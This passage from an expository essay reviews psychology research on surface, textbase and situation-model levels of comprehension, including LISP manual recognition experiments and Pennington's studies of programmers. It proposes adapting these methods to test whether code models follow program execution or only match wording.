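# Testing whether code models understand programs or match their text, using the textbase and situation-model distinction

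## Three levels of text understanding and how experiments separate them in people

After reading a page, a person may remember its exact words, only what it stated, or the scene it described, including things the page never mentioned. Psychologists of reading treat these as three levels of understanding, and since the 1980s they have run experiments that measure each level separately. They usually show readers sentences that differ from a text in controlled ways and check which differences the readers notice.

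A similar question arises about language models that work with computer programs. A program is a text that could have been worded differently, but it also describes a process in which values change step by step to produce a result. A model that answers correctly about the result may have computed it by following those steps, or it may have relied on similarities between the program's wording and programs in its training data. Both methods give the same answer on familiar programs, so accuracy on those programs does not show which one the model used.

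The reading experiments suggest testing code models by changing a program's wording and its behaviour independently. No published study appears to have applied the full design from reading research to language models that read code. The experiments on people are therefore the template for such a test, which would also share their problems.

### What each level holds

The scheme grew out of work by the psychologist Walter Kintsch and the linguist Teun van Dijk. In *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) described how readers turn a text into a connected structure of meanings, the text base, within the limits of working memory. Van Dijk and Kintsch's 1983 book, *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension*, made a further representation, the situation model, central. In a passage quoted by the psychologist Gernsbacher, they describe it as a representation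 of the events, actions and people a text is about, which readers activate and update as they read.

In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson give a short, everyday example: "The turtle sat on a log. A fish swam under the log."

The surface form is the exact wording of a text, including its word order and grammar. Someone who remembers the surface form would notice if a later version had "was sitting on a log" instead of "sat on a log".

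The textbase is what those words state. Psychologists usually write it as a set of propositions, each joining a relation to the things it relates, such as SIT-ON (turtle, log) and SWIM-UNDER (fish, log). These two propositions are connected because both include the log. A reader who remembers only the textbase will accept "Beneath the log swam a fish" as part of the text, because it states the second proposition in different words.

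The situation model represents the scene the text describes. In it, the turtle is above the fish, although neither sentence mentions both animals. It probably contains water as well. Kintsch and Rawson point out that a reader could work out the turtle's position from a logical rule (whatever sits on top of an object is higher than anything beneath that object), but that most people don't need one because they know about turtles, logs and fish and can picture the arrangement.

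The textbase is the middle level, between the exact wording and the situation model. Graesser and Zwaan describe it as a stripped-down record of the text's explicit propositions that preserves meaning but drops the exact wording and syntax. It also includes the few inferences a reader needs to make the sentences cohere, such as that the log in the second sentence is the log from the first. Because of its name, people often mistake the textbase for the wording itself and contrast only "the text" with "understanding". A test based on that contrast cannot separate a textbase from a situation model. A reader who accepts every paraphrase and rejects every change of meaning has shown a textbase, but may or may not have a situation model.

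Kintsch and Rawson illustrate the gap with a passage about heart valves, which explains that blood can flow from the upper chambers to the lower ones through openings that work like trapdoors. A reader could form a correct textbase, recite the passage, and report that it was about valves. But without prior knowledge of how the chambers lie, the same reader could not draw correct conclusions about how the heart works. Kintsch and Rawson use the word "levels" for kinds of information that comprehension produces, and do not claim that the mind stores each kind separately.

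For programs, the counterpart of the scene is what happens when the program runs, an idea that the psychologist Nancy Pennington developed in research on human programmers. A code model is a language model that people use to read, write or reason about programs. Take this one:

```
x = 3
y = x + 2
x = 10
print(y)
```

A program's state is the values of all its variables and the point execution has reached at a given moment. After the second line, x is 3 and y is 5. The third line changes x to 10, but y stays 5 because the second line does not run again, so the program prints 5. Output prediction is the task of saying what a program will print without running it. Someone who read every symbol correctly but treated the second line as an equation that always holds would answer 12.

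### The LISP manual experiments

Schmalhofer and Glavanov (1986), in *Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual*, measured all three levels with a technical text. They adapted a 742-word introduction to the programming language LISP from the first pages of a real manual. It explained which strings of characters count as legal data. The simplest legal item is an atom, such as PSY100. The readers were University of Colorado undergraduates who knew nothing about LISP.

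Half of the students expected to write a summary afterwards, and the other half expected a programming task with LISP expressions. If the textbase and the situation model are different products of reading, a change of goal should strengthen one at the expense of the other, whereas extra effort alone should strengthen both. In the first experiment, 64 students read the manual one sentence at a time at their own pace. The summary group averaged 407 seconds and the programming group 326. The summary group spent the most time per word on the introduction, outline and closing summary, while the programming group slowed down most where the manual introduced LISP's basic concepts.

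For the second experiment, Schmalhofer and Glavanov recruited another 64 students and fixed the total study time at nine minutes, so that differences in reading time could not explain the results. In a recognition test immediately afterwards, the students judged whether each test sentence had appeared word for word in the manual. The researchers took 20 sentences from the manual's worked examples and wrote three altered versions of each. Each student saw one version of every sentence, with five originals and five of each altered type. A tone sounded every two seconds, and at each tone the student pressed "yes" or "no", which recorded how the judgement developed. Judgements settled after about five seconds, and the rates below pool the responses from then on.

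| Sentence type | Example | What still agrees with the manual | Yes-rate, summary goal | Yes-rate, knowledge goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | PSY100 is a legal atom, that concludes with a number. | Wording, meaning, facts about LISP | 0.726 | 0.760 |
| Paraphrased | PSY100 is a legal atom, which ends with a numeral. | Meaning, facts about LISP | 0.732 | 0.636 |
| Meaning-changed | PSY100 is a legal atom, which begins with a letter. | Facts about LISP | 0.489 | 0.564 |
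| Correctness-changed | PSY.100 is a legal atom, that contains a dot. | None of these | 0.165 | 0.161 |

The meaning-changed sentence is true, since PSY100 begins with a letter, but the original sentence made a different point about it. The correctness-changed sentence is false, because a dot makes the string illegal. Each row lacks one kind of agreement that the row above it has, so the drop in yes-rate between them estimates how much readers relied on that kind of information. A program could be changed in the same ways to make four versions.

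The students were told to judge only the wording, so they should have accepted the original sentences and rejected all the others. But the summarising group accepted paraphrases as often as originals. Both groups accepted about half of the sentences that were true of LISP but differed in meaning from anything in the manual, and they rejected more than four in five of the false statements about LISP. Even when asked about wording, these readers seem to have relied heavily on whether a sentence could have been true.

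The comparison between the last two rows may also reflect memory for the exact text, however. The meaning-changed sentence keeps the manual's opening clause word for word, while the correctness-changed sentence adds a dot to the string. A student who remembered "PSY100" exactly could reject "PSY.100" without knowing any rule of LISP. Schmalhofer and Glavanov chose changes like the dot because readers find them hard to notice, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Tests of code models have the same problem, because changing what a program does requires changing some of its characters or its input.

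### From yes-rates to d-prime

A student may say yes to a test sentence because it seems familiar or because that student says yes to nearly everything, and yes-rates don't separate the two. Psychologists therefore use d-prime, a measure from signal detection theory of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart. The theory assumes that familiarity varies along a normal curve for each kind of sentence, and that a person says yes whenever a sentence's familiarity passes a personal cutoff, which is lower for people who say yes more readily. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation, so it doesn't change when the cutoff moves.

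The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the yes-rate for items that should draw more yes responses, and F is the rate for items that should draw fewer. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d-prime of 0 means the person cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The formula assumes both curves have the same spread.

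With four sentence types there are three neighbouring pairs, and so three scores. For the summarising group the four rates 0.726, 0.732, 0.489 and 0.165 convert to z-values of 0.60, 0.62, −0.03 and −0.97. Subtracting each from its neighbour gives:

- wording (original against paraphrased): 0.60 − 0.62, or about −0.02
- textbase (paraphrased against meaning-changed): 0.62 − (−0.03), or about 0.65
- situation model (meaning-changed against correctness-changed): −0.03 − (−0.97), or about 0.95 before rounding the z-values

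These numbers differ from the published ones. Schmalhofer and Glavanov calculated three scores for every student and then averaged across students.

| Level | Summary goal, pooled | Summary goal, published | Knowledge goal, pooled | Knowledge goal, published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Textbase | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Situation model | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.42 |

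The gap arises because z is nonlinear, so the average of several z-values is generally not the z-value of their average. Suppose one student says yes to 90% of the paraphrased sentences and 60% of the meaning-changed ones, and a more cautious student says yes to 40% and 10%. Each has a d-prime of 1.03. When their answers are pooled, the rates become 65% and 35% and d-prime falls to 0.77, so pooling people with different cutoffs makes them look less discriminating than any of them is.

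Small samples add a second distortion. With five sentences of a type per student, some students will accept all five or none, and z has no finite value for an acceptance rate of 1 or 0. The researcher then has to substitute a less extreme rate, and the choice of rate affects the average. So a new result can be compared with the 1986 scores only if it is calculated the same way.

By both methods, the situation model scored highest in each group, but only in the knowledge group was its score reliably above the other two. In the summarising group, the textbase and situation scores did not differ reliably, though both exceeded the score for wording. The two groups did about equally well overall, but the students who expected to write a summary had a stronger textbase, while those who expected to program had a stronger situation model. That is hard to explain if one group simply read more carefully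 than the other.

Contrary to the prediction, the students who wanted to learn LISP also remembered the wording better, at 0.38 against −0.10. Schmalhofer and Glavanov suspected that these students had studied the examples more closely and still had them in short-term memory. They ran a third experiment with 64 new students, who spent about 15 minutes on an unrelated text between studying and being tested. After this delay, the researchers found no reliable memory for wording in either group and concluded that this memory was very weak or gone.

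The yes-rates are less clear-cut. At the last tone, the summarising group still accepted 80% of originals and 65% of paraphrases. The situation scores held up well, and the knowledge group again ended higher. But the groups no longer differed reliably in textbase memory, and when both experiments were analysed together, reading goal had only a marginal effect on the pattern of scores. The evidence that readers use all three kinds of information is stronger than the evidence that a reading goal can strengthen one at the expense of another.

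The third experiment also showed that readers noticed a sentence was wrong about LISP well before they could decide that a true sentence had not been in the manual. One second after a sentence appeared, the summarising group accepted 59% of the correctness-changed sentences, not far from the rate for the other types. By five seconds this had fallen to 18%. Acceptance of the meaning-changed sentences fell much more slowly, from 66% at one second to 55% at five and 43% at eleven.

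All of this comes from one short manual, and the researchers themselves asked for other texts and other readers.

### What people forget, and how fast

If the levels are different, time might affect them differently. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, analysed an experiment on this by Susan Zimny, a co-author. Zimny wrote 18 texts of 150 to 200 words about familiar routines, such as a man called Nick going to the movies, and included some details that don't belong to the routine, such as the polka dots on his girlfriend's dress. For most texts, nobody knows what situation model a reader will build, so she chose routines like a trip to the movies, for which earlier research had established what people expect.

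Each text came with five test sentences. One was old, meaning it had appeared in the text, one was a paraphrase, and one was an inference that readers would reliably draw although the text did not state it. The other two were new, one fitting the context and one unrelated to it. Zimny used three versions of each text, so that the same test sentence was old for some readers and a paraphrase or an inference for others. One group took the test immediately, and three other groups took it after 40 minutes, two days or four days.

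Right after reading, people said yes only on strong evidence, but by the fourth day they said yes on much weaker evidence. To correct for this shift, Kintsch and colleagues converted all the rates to d-prime, using the unrelated new sentences as the baseline, and then took differences. Old minus paraphrase gave the strength of memory for the wording, paraphrase minus inference gave that for the textbase, and inference minus the fitting new sentence gave that for the situation model.

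Memory for wording appeared only on the immediate test. The textbase began strong and weakened with delay but was still above zero after four days. The situation model stayed high throughout.

Kintsch and colleagues caution that forgetting rates depend on the task and the material. In other settings, people often remember wording for a long time, and they do forget situations. Kintsch and colleagues also doubt that "inferences" form a single class of sentence. Someone who reads a story about Nick at the movies can infer with near certainty that Nick wore pants, yet the researchers would expect readers to treat that sentence much like a false one. Zimny selected typical, well-behaved inferences for her test, so the results extend only to sentences like them.

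The same paper reports a second experiment, in which 39 people studied short texts about LISP. About half had never programmed, and the rest knew Pascal but not LISP. One text described a function called FIRST, which extracts the first item from a combined expression. On sentences taken straight from the texts, the two groups performed alike, and both ended at 93 or 94% correct.

The two groups differed in how they judged inferences. The beginners tended to accept a correct inference at first but grew less sure the longer they considered it, while the programmers accepted more correct inferences over time and ended with a higher acceptance rate. Kintsch and colleagues concluded that the beginners were judging by overlap with the words and statements of the text, while the programmers could also draw on a situation model built from what they already knew about functions. The evidence is modest,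 since only the interaction between group and time was reliable, not the effect of either alone. But it does show that the two groups responded differently to what followed from the text even though they scored equally on what it stated.

Schmalhofer (1984), in *Distinct Characteristics of Verbatim, Propositional and Situational Representations in Text Comprehension*, reports a similar contrast. Students without programming experience remembered only the text of a LISP manual, while those with experience also gained general knowledge of LISP. This is slightly at odds with the 1986 results, where complete beginners had situation scores above 1. Perhaps the rules for a legal atom are simple enough for a beginner to apply straight from the page, while the idea of a function is not.

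A different method leads to the same three levels. In *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation*, Frank, Koppen and colleagues (2007) describe a series of experiments by Fletcher and Chrysler (1990), which they consider compelling evidence for the distinction. Participants read ten stories, each ranking five things. In one, a collector called George owns a Persian rug, a painting, a necklace, a vase and a statue, in rising order of price, and his wife is angry that the necklace cost more than the carpet. Participants later saw that last statement without its final word and chose between two endings.

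When the choice was "carpet" or "rug", only memory for the wording could help. "Carpet" and "painting" gave the sentence different meanings, but both versions were true because the necklace cost more than either item. "Carpet" and "vase" also differed in the situation they described, because the vase cost more than the necklace. Readers did better than chance on "carpet" or "rug", better still on "carpet" or "painting", and best on "carpet" or "vase". Because they had to pick one of two words, a general tendency to say yes could not inflate their scores. The method also changes only a single noun at the end of the sentence, which is about as close as prose comes to changing the situation without changing the text.

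### Whether one forgetting function is enough

The natural reading of the forgetting data is that memory for wording decays quickly, the textbase more slowly and the situation model hardly at all. Kintsch and colleagues built this pattern into their mathematical model, which represented a text as a network of linked elements and simulated delay by weakening the links. For neighbouring elements of the surface form, they set the link strength at 3 immediately after reading, 2 after a short delay and 0 after a long one. For the textbase they used 3, 2 and 1, and they left the situation model's links unchanged. The model fitted the yes-rates closely, but because the researchers had assumed the different rates of forgetting, the fit is not independent evidence for those rates.

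Anderson, Budiu and Reder (2001), in *A Theory of Sentence Memory as Part of A General Theory*, showed that the same data do not require them. They worked within ACT-R, a general theory of cognition that takes the form of a computer simulation. In ACT-R every item in memory, whatever it encodes, gains and loses strength by one equation:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

B is the item's base strength, each t is the time since one of the occasions on which the person used it, and d is the rate of decay. Anderson and colleagues fixed d at 0.5 for everything. Although everything decays at the same rate, wording disappears first because storing it takes more links between elements. The simulation uses eight links to store the syntax of "Bob paid the waiter" and three to store the bare proposition. If, for illustration, each link survives with a probability of 0.9, the complete syntax survives 43%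 of the time and the complete proposition 73%. If the probability falls to 0.7, the figures are 6% and 34%.

This account has another explanation for why the situation model lasts. During reading, the simulation gives each sentence a pointer to something already in long-term memory, such as general knowledge of what happens at a cinema. That knowledge is old and well practised, and the equation makes old memories decay slowly. Over four days, the contribution of a single encounter shrinks about 76-fold if the encounter was one minute old at the start, but only by about half of one per cent if it was a year old.

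The simulation also chooses between two ways of answering, searching memory for the sentence or only checking whether the sentence fits the routine. Searching is always slower. It is more accurate at first but loses that advantage as memories weaken. For Zimny's experiment, the simulation always searched at the immediate test, searched about half the time at 40 minutes, and never searched after two days. So the growing acceptance of paraphrases and inferences comes partly from a change of strategy. The simulated yes-rates correlated at 0.956 with the real ones. To get this fit, Anderson and colleagues had to place a much lower value on accuracy than in their simulation of a related experiment, and to double the rate of slips. They also had no response times from Zimny's readers to check the assumed speeds against.

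A later study by Fisher and Radvansky (2018), summarised in Parra, Antes and Radvansky's *Event Cognition and Holistic versus Fragmented Remembering and Forgetting* (2024), tested memory for stories at delays of up to 12 weeks. Readers forgot the wording soon after reading. Memory for the textbase lasted longer, but dropped sharply after a week and continued to decline, while memory for the described events showed little forgetting over the whole period. These results extend Zimny's pattern from days to months. They are somewhat harder to explain with the single-function account, because Anderson and colleagues expected acceptance of inferences to begin falling after about four days, as people lost the connection between a story and the routine behind it. They do not refute that account, which already predicts different forgetting curves from differences in complexity and practice, and a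 longer-lasting pointer might be enough to explain the new result.

The objection therefore removes one argument for the three levels, that each must be a separate kind of memory because each decays at its own rate. Anderson and colleagues state that they do not dispute the levels themselves, and they describe the assumption of three types of representation as more or less forced by the data. Their simulation cannot do the task without a record of syntax, a record of propositions and a link to the situation. The objection also doesn't affect the four-sentence test, which compares types of sentence at a single moment and needs no theory of forgetting. The test therefore suits work on code models, which usually have the whole program in their input when they answer.

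The objection does cast doubt on the idea that readers build a situation model while they read. In the ACT-R account, they build almost none of it then. They store a pointer and work out the answer later if a question about the situation comes up. Schmalhofer and Glavanov had already considered a version of this explanation for their own results, in which readers keep a single record of what the text stated and use it to judge the plausibility of a test sentence when they see it. They replied that the students who wanted to learn LISP should then have remembered statements about LISP's details better than the other group, since they had studied those details. In the second experiment, their textbase scores were lower instead. The reply depends on that difference, but in the third experiment the two groups had about the same textbase scores.

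## What counts as the textbase and the situation model of a program

Before writing paraphrased or meaning-changed versions of a program, a tester has to decide what the program states and what situation it describes. This decision is rarely needed for prose, since the sentences about the turtle and the log plainly describe a turtle and a log. But a program that averages customers' orders describes both a series of changes to values inside a computer and a business calculation about customers. Researchers who applied the reading scheme to programs mostly treated the business calculation as the situation. A test of whether code models follow execution has to treat the changes to values as the situation instead.

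### Five kinds of information in one program

The main source for the scheme is Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, a report that appeared in the journal *Cognitive Psychology* the following year. Pennington treated a program as a set of instructions, much like a recipe. Her example was a 15-line segment in COBOL, a business language that resembles English. It reads a file of clients and their orders for the month and prints the average order among the clients who ordered something. In Python the same steps look like this:

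```
clients = 0
total = 0
inactive = 0
record = read_next()
while record.id != 999999:
    clients = clients + 1
    total = total + record.quantity
    if record.quantity == 0:
        inactive = inactive + 1
    record = read_next()
active = clients - inactive
client_avg = total / clients
active_avg = total / active
print(active_avg)
```

The record numbered 999999 is not a client but a marker for the end of the file.

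Pennington distinguished five kinds of information in such a program and wrote questions about each. In her sample questions, COUNT-CLIENTS corresponds to `clients` in the Python version, ORDER-REC-ID corresponds to `record.id`, and ORDER-EXIT is the point where the segment ends.

| Kind | What it concerns | Sample question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | What a single statement does | Is TOTAL-ORDERS initialized to zero? | Yes, near the start |
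| Control flow | The order in which statements run | Is the last record in ORDER-FILE counted in COUNT-CLIENTS? | No, the loop stops at the end marker |
| Data flow | Which values go into which others | Will the value of COUNT-CLIENTS affect the value of ACTIVE-AVG? | Yes, through the number of active clients |
| State | Which conditions hold at a given moment, and what they trigger | When ORDER-EXIT is reached, will ORDER-REC-ID have a particular known value? | Yes, 999999, because nothing else ends the loop |
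| Function | What the program achieves | Will an average be computed? | Yes |

A recipe contains the same kinds of information. In Pennington's example of spaghetti carbonara, the function is to make the dish, and the control flow is the order of the steps. The data flow is where each ingredient goes, such as half of the cheese to the table and half into the egg mixture. The state determines when the cook does something, such as heat the bowl.

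The questions require different amounts of reasoning. A reader can answer the question about operations from a single line of code. No single line contains the answer to the question about state, so the reader has to work out that the loop could have ended in only one way. The sample question about function requires almost no reasoning, because a variable name ending in "AVG" reveals the answer. Anyone using these categories to test code models would have to check each question for such clues.

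Pennington's program model corresponds to the textbase, and her domain model corresponds to the situation model. Détienne (1996) explains in *What model(s) for program understanding?* that operations and control flow belong to the program model, while function and data flow belong to the domain model. Pennington assigned state to neither, writing "Unknown" beside it in a table that matches each kind of relation in a program to a form of mental representation.

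### What professional programmers understood first

Pennington wanted to know which of these relations organise a programmer's memory of a program. One possibility was control flow, with statements grouped into sequences, loops and conditionals. The other was plans, the stock patterns that programmers use to accomplish particular tasks. The plan for a running total, for example, has a line that sets the total to zero and a line inside the loop that adds to it.

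If programmers group lines by control flow, `total = 0` belongs with `record = read_next()`, since both are in the opening sequence. If they group lines by plan, it belongs with `total = total + record.quantity`. People recognise an item faster when they have just seen another item close to it in memory, so recognition speed can show which grouping a programmer uses.

Eighty professional programmers took part, half working in COBOL and half in FORTRAN, with an average of about ten years of experience. They studied eight 15-line segments from programs in use around Chicago, spending three 90-second periods on each, and answered six yes-or-no questions per segment. After the last period, they also judged whether each statement in a list had been in the segment.

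The programmers recognised a statement 105 milliseconds faster when the statement before it came from the same control-flow unit than when it came from the same plan. Responses took about two and a half seconds. Among the quarter with the best comprehension scores, the gap was 237 milliseconds. Pennington had balanced the pairs for distance in the text, repeated names and similar syntax. The effect was reliable across programmers but narrowly missed the usual significance threshold across statements, so it is less certain that other code would give the same result. The false statements on the list joined familiar variable names to the wrong operations, and none was a paraphrase, so the test could not separate memory for a program's wording from memory for what it states, as the four-sentence test on the LISP manual could.

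The error rates on the comprehension questions fit the same pattern. The programmers got 15% of the questions about operations wrong, 21% of those about control flow, 28% about data flow, 30% about state and 34% about function. Guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. Pennington concluded that programmers first work out a program's procedure from its text and its purpose later. The best readers made far fewer errors on function, but they also showed the strongest grouping by control flow.

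State questions took the longest to answer, and Pennington concluded that people find state hard to compute. But the programmers answered from memory, so a code model that can consult the program could fail for different reasons.

The programming language seemed to matter too. In the COBOL version of the order program, the loop body appears below the statements that run after it, so the order on the page differs from the order of execution. In the FORTRAN version, the two orders match. FORTRAN programmers did better on control flow and COBOL programmers did better on data flow. This difference, too, was reliable only across programmers, not across questions. If the difference is real, a program's layout affects how easily people extract the information stated in it.

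### Whether a task changes what programmers understand

For a second study, Pennington invited back 40 of the 80 programmers, those with the best and worst comprehension scores. They worked on a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used in designing industrial plants. It tracked the space available for electrical cables and the cables assigned to it. The programmers studied the program for 45 minutes, wrote a summary and answered 20 questions. They then had 30 minutes to change it so that it produced an extra output file and a list of exceptions. Afterward they wrote another summary and answered 20 matching questions. Half of them thought aloud as they worked.

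After the study period, the programmers made the fewest errors on control flow, slightly more on data flow, and more still on function and state. After the modification task, they made the fewest errors on data flow and function, and more on control flow. The change was larger among those who thought aloud.

Pennington took this as a sign that the modification task, and not just the additional time, had changed the programmers' understanding. The two groups had equal time, so time alone cannot explain the difference between them. But both groups made the modification and differed in whether they talked, so the difference between them cannot show the effect of the task either. Détienne points out that the procedure cannot distinguish the effect of the goal from the effect of reading for longer. Doing so would have required a group that spent the extra half hour only reading. Détienne also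 notes that the programmers knew from the start that they would have to modify the program, yet they began with the same pattern as the people in the first study, who only had to prepare for questions. Perhaps a goal has little effect on reading until it is specific enough for readers to tell which parts of a program matter.

Pennington's case for a situation model rests partly on the programmers' summaries. In those written after the study period, 57% of the statements described procedures and only 13% described functions. The programmers mostly described procedures in terms of files, searches and computations, but functions in terms of cables, space and buildings. Pennington suggested, while calling the idea speculative, that programmers build a textbase organised by procedure and then a separate situation model in terms of real-world objects. By this account, the situation is the building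 with its cables, and the values of the program's variables are only a way to keep track of it.

She also asked the programmers to explain their answers and used the explanations to remove lucky guesses, which raised the stronger group's error rate from 25% to about 40%. A yes-or-no score can therefore considerably overstate understanding, even among professionals.

### Experts and novices on an object-oriented program

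Object-oriented programs, which became common after Pennington's studies, consist of classes. A class defines one kind of object, such as a course or a professor, including its data and the routines that work on that data. One class can inherit from another, so a researcher class might include everything in an employee class. In *Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck extended both of Pennington's models to cover such programs. Their program model also includes whole routines, and their situation model also includes objects, the relationships between them, and the requests that one object sends to another.

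The participants were 30 professional C++ programmers and 21 advanced students who knew C but had only a basic knowledge of C++. They studied a database program for a small university, which had about 550 lines and 10 classes spread over 23 files. After 35 minutes, they answered 54 yes-or-no questions. They then spent 90 minutes either documenting the program for a colleague or reusing parts of it to build a library database, and answered another 54 questions. Each round had six questions in each of nine categories, so guessing would average 3 out of 6 per category.

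| Questions | Experts | Novices | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situation model, all | 4.56 | 4.10 | 4.36 |
| Situation model, objects and goals | 5.00 | 4.36 | 4.74 |
| Situation model, data flow and requests between objects | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | 3.62 |
| Program model | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | 3.55 |

Burkhardt and colleagues predicted that experts would have a better situation model but not a better program model, and their results matched the prediction. They concluded that the distinction between the two models also holds for object-oriented programs.

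The evidence is weaker than that suggests. At 3.55 out of 6, the program-model scores were close to guessing, so they could show little expert advantage. The experts' advantage also came entirely from questions about objects and goals. One of these asks whether the program defines a class called "Schedule", and another asks whether the "Researcher" class inherits from the "Employee" class. The code states both facts, so a good memory for the textbase, or even for the names, would be enough to answer correctly. Experts had no reliable advantage on questions about data flow and requests between objects, which a reader has to work out by following the program.

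Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck give a fuller account in *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, reporting scores of 73% for the situation model and 59% for the program model. They warn against concluding that one model was stronger, because nobody had calibrated the two sets of questions for difficulty. The same doubt applies to Pennington's ranking of five kinds of question, although her short programs probably made the questions easier to compare. It is safer to compare scores on one kind of question under two conditions, as when experts and novices answer the same items.

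The fuller account also gives evidence on whether reading goals affect understanding. Among those documenting the program, experts scored 78% on the situation model and novices 69%. Among those reusing it, novices rose from 63% before the task to 75% after it, about level with the experts, while their program model did not improve reliably. Both tasks lasted 90 minutes, so this is better evidence than Pennington's for an effect of goals. But the reuse group had only ten novices, and documenting did not strengthen the program model in particular, although the researchers had expected it to.

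### Run-time state and real-world purpose

All of these researchers put a program's purpose, but not its state, in the situation model. Other researchers separate the textbase from the situation model differently. Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*, reviewed 187 articles and reported that the field has not agreed on what it means to understand a program.

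Carsten Schulte's Block Model (2008), a scheme from computing education, separates a program's execution from its purpose. Kansas State University's *The Block Model* describes it as a grid. The rows run from single elements of the language, through blocks of lines and the relations between blocks, to the whole program. The columns are the program's text surface, its execution and its goals. For the loop in the order program, the text column holds the lines that belong together, the execution column holds what happens as they repeat, and the goals column holds the aim of adding up the month's orders. Izu, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Fostering Program Comprehension in Novice Programmers*, used the grid to classify exercises for beginners, and *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) uses it to compare people and language models on deliberately obscured code. But the execution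 column covers both control flow and data flow, which Pennington had put in different models, so the grid doesn't show where a textbase ends.

The order program shows how a reader could understand one without the other. Suppose the file lists four clients who ordered 10, 0, 20 and 0 items. The variables then change as follows.

| After reading | `clients` | `total` | `inactive` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
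| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 30 | 2 |

Two clients were active, so the program divides 30 by 2 and prints 15.

A reader who understands only the program's purpose can get the same answer. This reader infers from names such as `inactive` and `active_avg` that the program averages the orders of clients who bought something, sees that two clients bought 30 items between them, and answers 15 without following the loop. If the first line is changed to `clients = 1`, the program counts five clients, treats three as active, and prints 10. The same reader still answers 15, which is what the program should have printed.

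By contrast, if the variables are called `a`, `b` and `c`, someone who understands only the state can still trace the values and will correctly answer 15 for the original and 10 for the altered version. But they cannot tell that the numbers relate to clients, or that 10 is a mistake.

Real programmers come close to both extremes. *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986), the final report on the same project, described two kinds of weak reader from the cable study. Some followed the listing in great detail but rarely asked why the program did what it did. Others jumped to conclusions about the building and its cables from a variable name or a single action, and sometimes invented fanciful stories. The best readers went back and forth between the code and the cables. After working out a procedure, they asked whether it made sense for cables, and after guessing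 a purpose, they checked the code for what that purpose implied. Pennington called the code side the program world and the cable side the domain world. She placed changes in data values in the program world and the situation model in the domain world.

### What each choice commits a test to

The choice decides which pairs of programs describe the same situation, and so which edits a tester can use as controls.

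| Change to the order program | Run-time behaviour | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace every name with a single letter | Same | Same, but the reader loses most of the evidence for it |
| Start `clients` at 1 | Different | Same, but the program no longer achieves it |
| Rename everything so that it averages rainfall on wet days | Same | Different |
| Add up the orders in one loop and count the clients in another | Same output, different steps | Same |

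Under the purpose reading, renaming variables can change the situation a program describes. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) gives the example of a line that subtracts `sold` from `pcboards`, which a programmer with a situation model understands as reducing the stock of circuit boards. If the names become `x` and `y`, the line still turns 40 and 15 into 25, but nothing in it refers to circuit boards. A code model that then fails to describe the purpose may still have understood the original. Under the run-time reading, renaming leaves the situation unchanged, so a code model that follows execution should give the same answers before and after.

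The two readings also need different answer keys. A tester can check answers about run-time behaviour by running the program and recording what happens. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) explains that programs suit the study of understanding in language models because the result of executing a program defines its meaning precisely, which is not true of ordinary language. To check answers about purpose, the tester needs a specification or human judges, who may accept several descriptions of one program, some vaguer than others. For example, "It calculates an average" is true of the order program but omits the exclusion of clients who ordered nothing.

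From here on, the situation model of a program means a representation of its run-time behaviour, which consists of the states it passes through on a given input and the output it produces. Data flow counts as run-time behaviour, since a tester can usually settle whether one value affects another by changing the first and rerunning the program. Purpose is separate and needs its own questions. The textbase covers the operations written in the program and the rules for their order, whatever names or syntax express them.

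On the run-time reading, a program's situation model still contains information that is not in the text, which is what made it interesting in prose. No line of the order program contains the number 15, just as neither sentence about the log says that the turtle is above the fish. Someone could also know every operation and the order of the steps, and so have a complete textbase, without tracing any values through the loop.

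Most of the supporting evidence from research on people doesn't apply to this choice. Pennington found evidence for a second representation of function and data flow, and Burkhardt and colleagues found that experts had an advantage on objects and goals. Neither finding shows that programmers keep a separate representation of run-time state, and Pennington's results on state suggest that they often have trouble working it out. A test for code models can still use the design of the reading experiments, but the studies of programmers don't provide a human score to compare its results with.

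The two levels are also harder to separate in a program. Readers of the passage on heart valves needed to know how the heart's chambers are arranged, which was not in the passage. A reader of a program needs only the text, the input and the rules of the language, and with enough patience can derive every state from them. A reader who follows execution correctly may therefore still give a wrong answer because of a slip in a long calculation. A Python interpreter would answer every question about state correctly, but nobody would say it knows what a client is.

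A model that scores high on run-time questions might therefore still fail to find the fault in the version that starts `clients` at 1. Finding it requires both the program's output, 10, and the actual average order, 15.

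## Writing the test items

A program's situation is defined here as its run-time behaviour, so a tester can write versions of a program that differ from the original in wording, in the operations they state, or in the values they compute. Schmalhofer and Glavanov did the equivalent with sentences about LISP. The procedure below adapts their test to programs and is not an established method.

Parts of it do have precedents. Since at least *COSET* (2019), benchmark designers have paired edits that preserve a program's behaviour with edits that change it. The closest precedent for asking whether two programs behave alike is CETBench, which Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*. It has seven types of edit, each with one form that preserves behaviour and one that breaks it. For example, one form turns a `for` loop into an equivalent `while`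 loop, and the other makes the same conversion but updates the counter wrongly.

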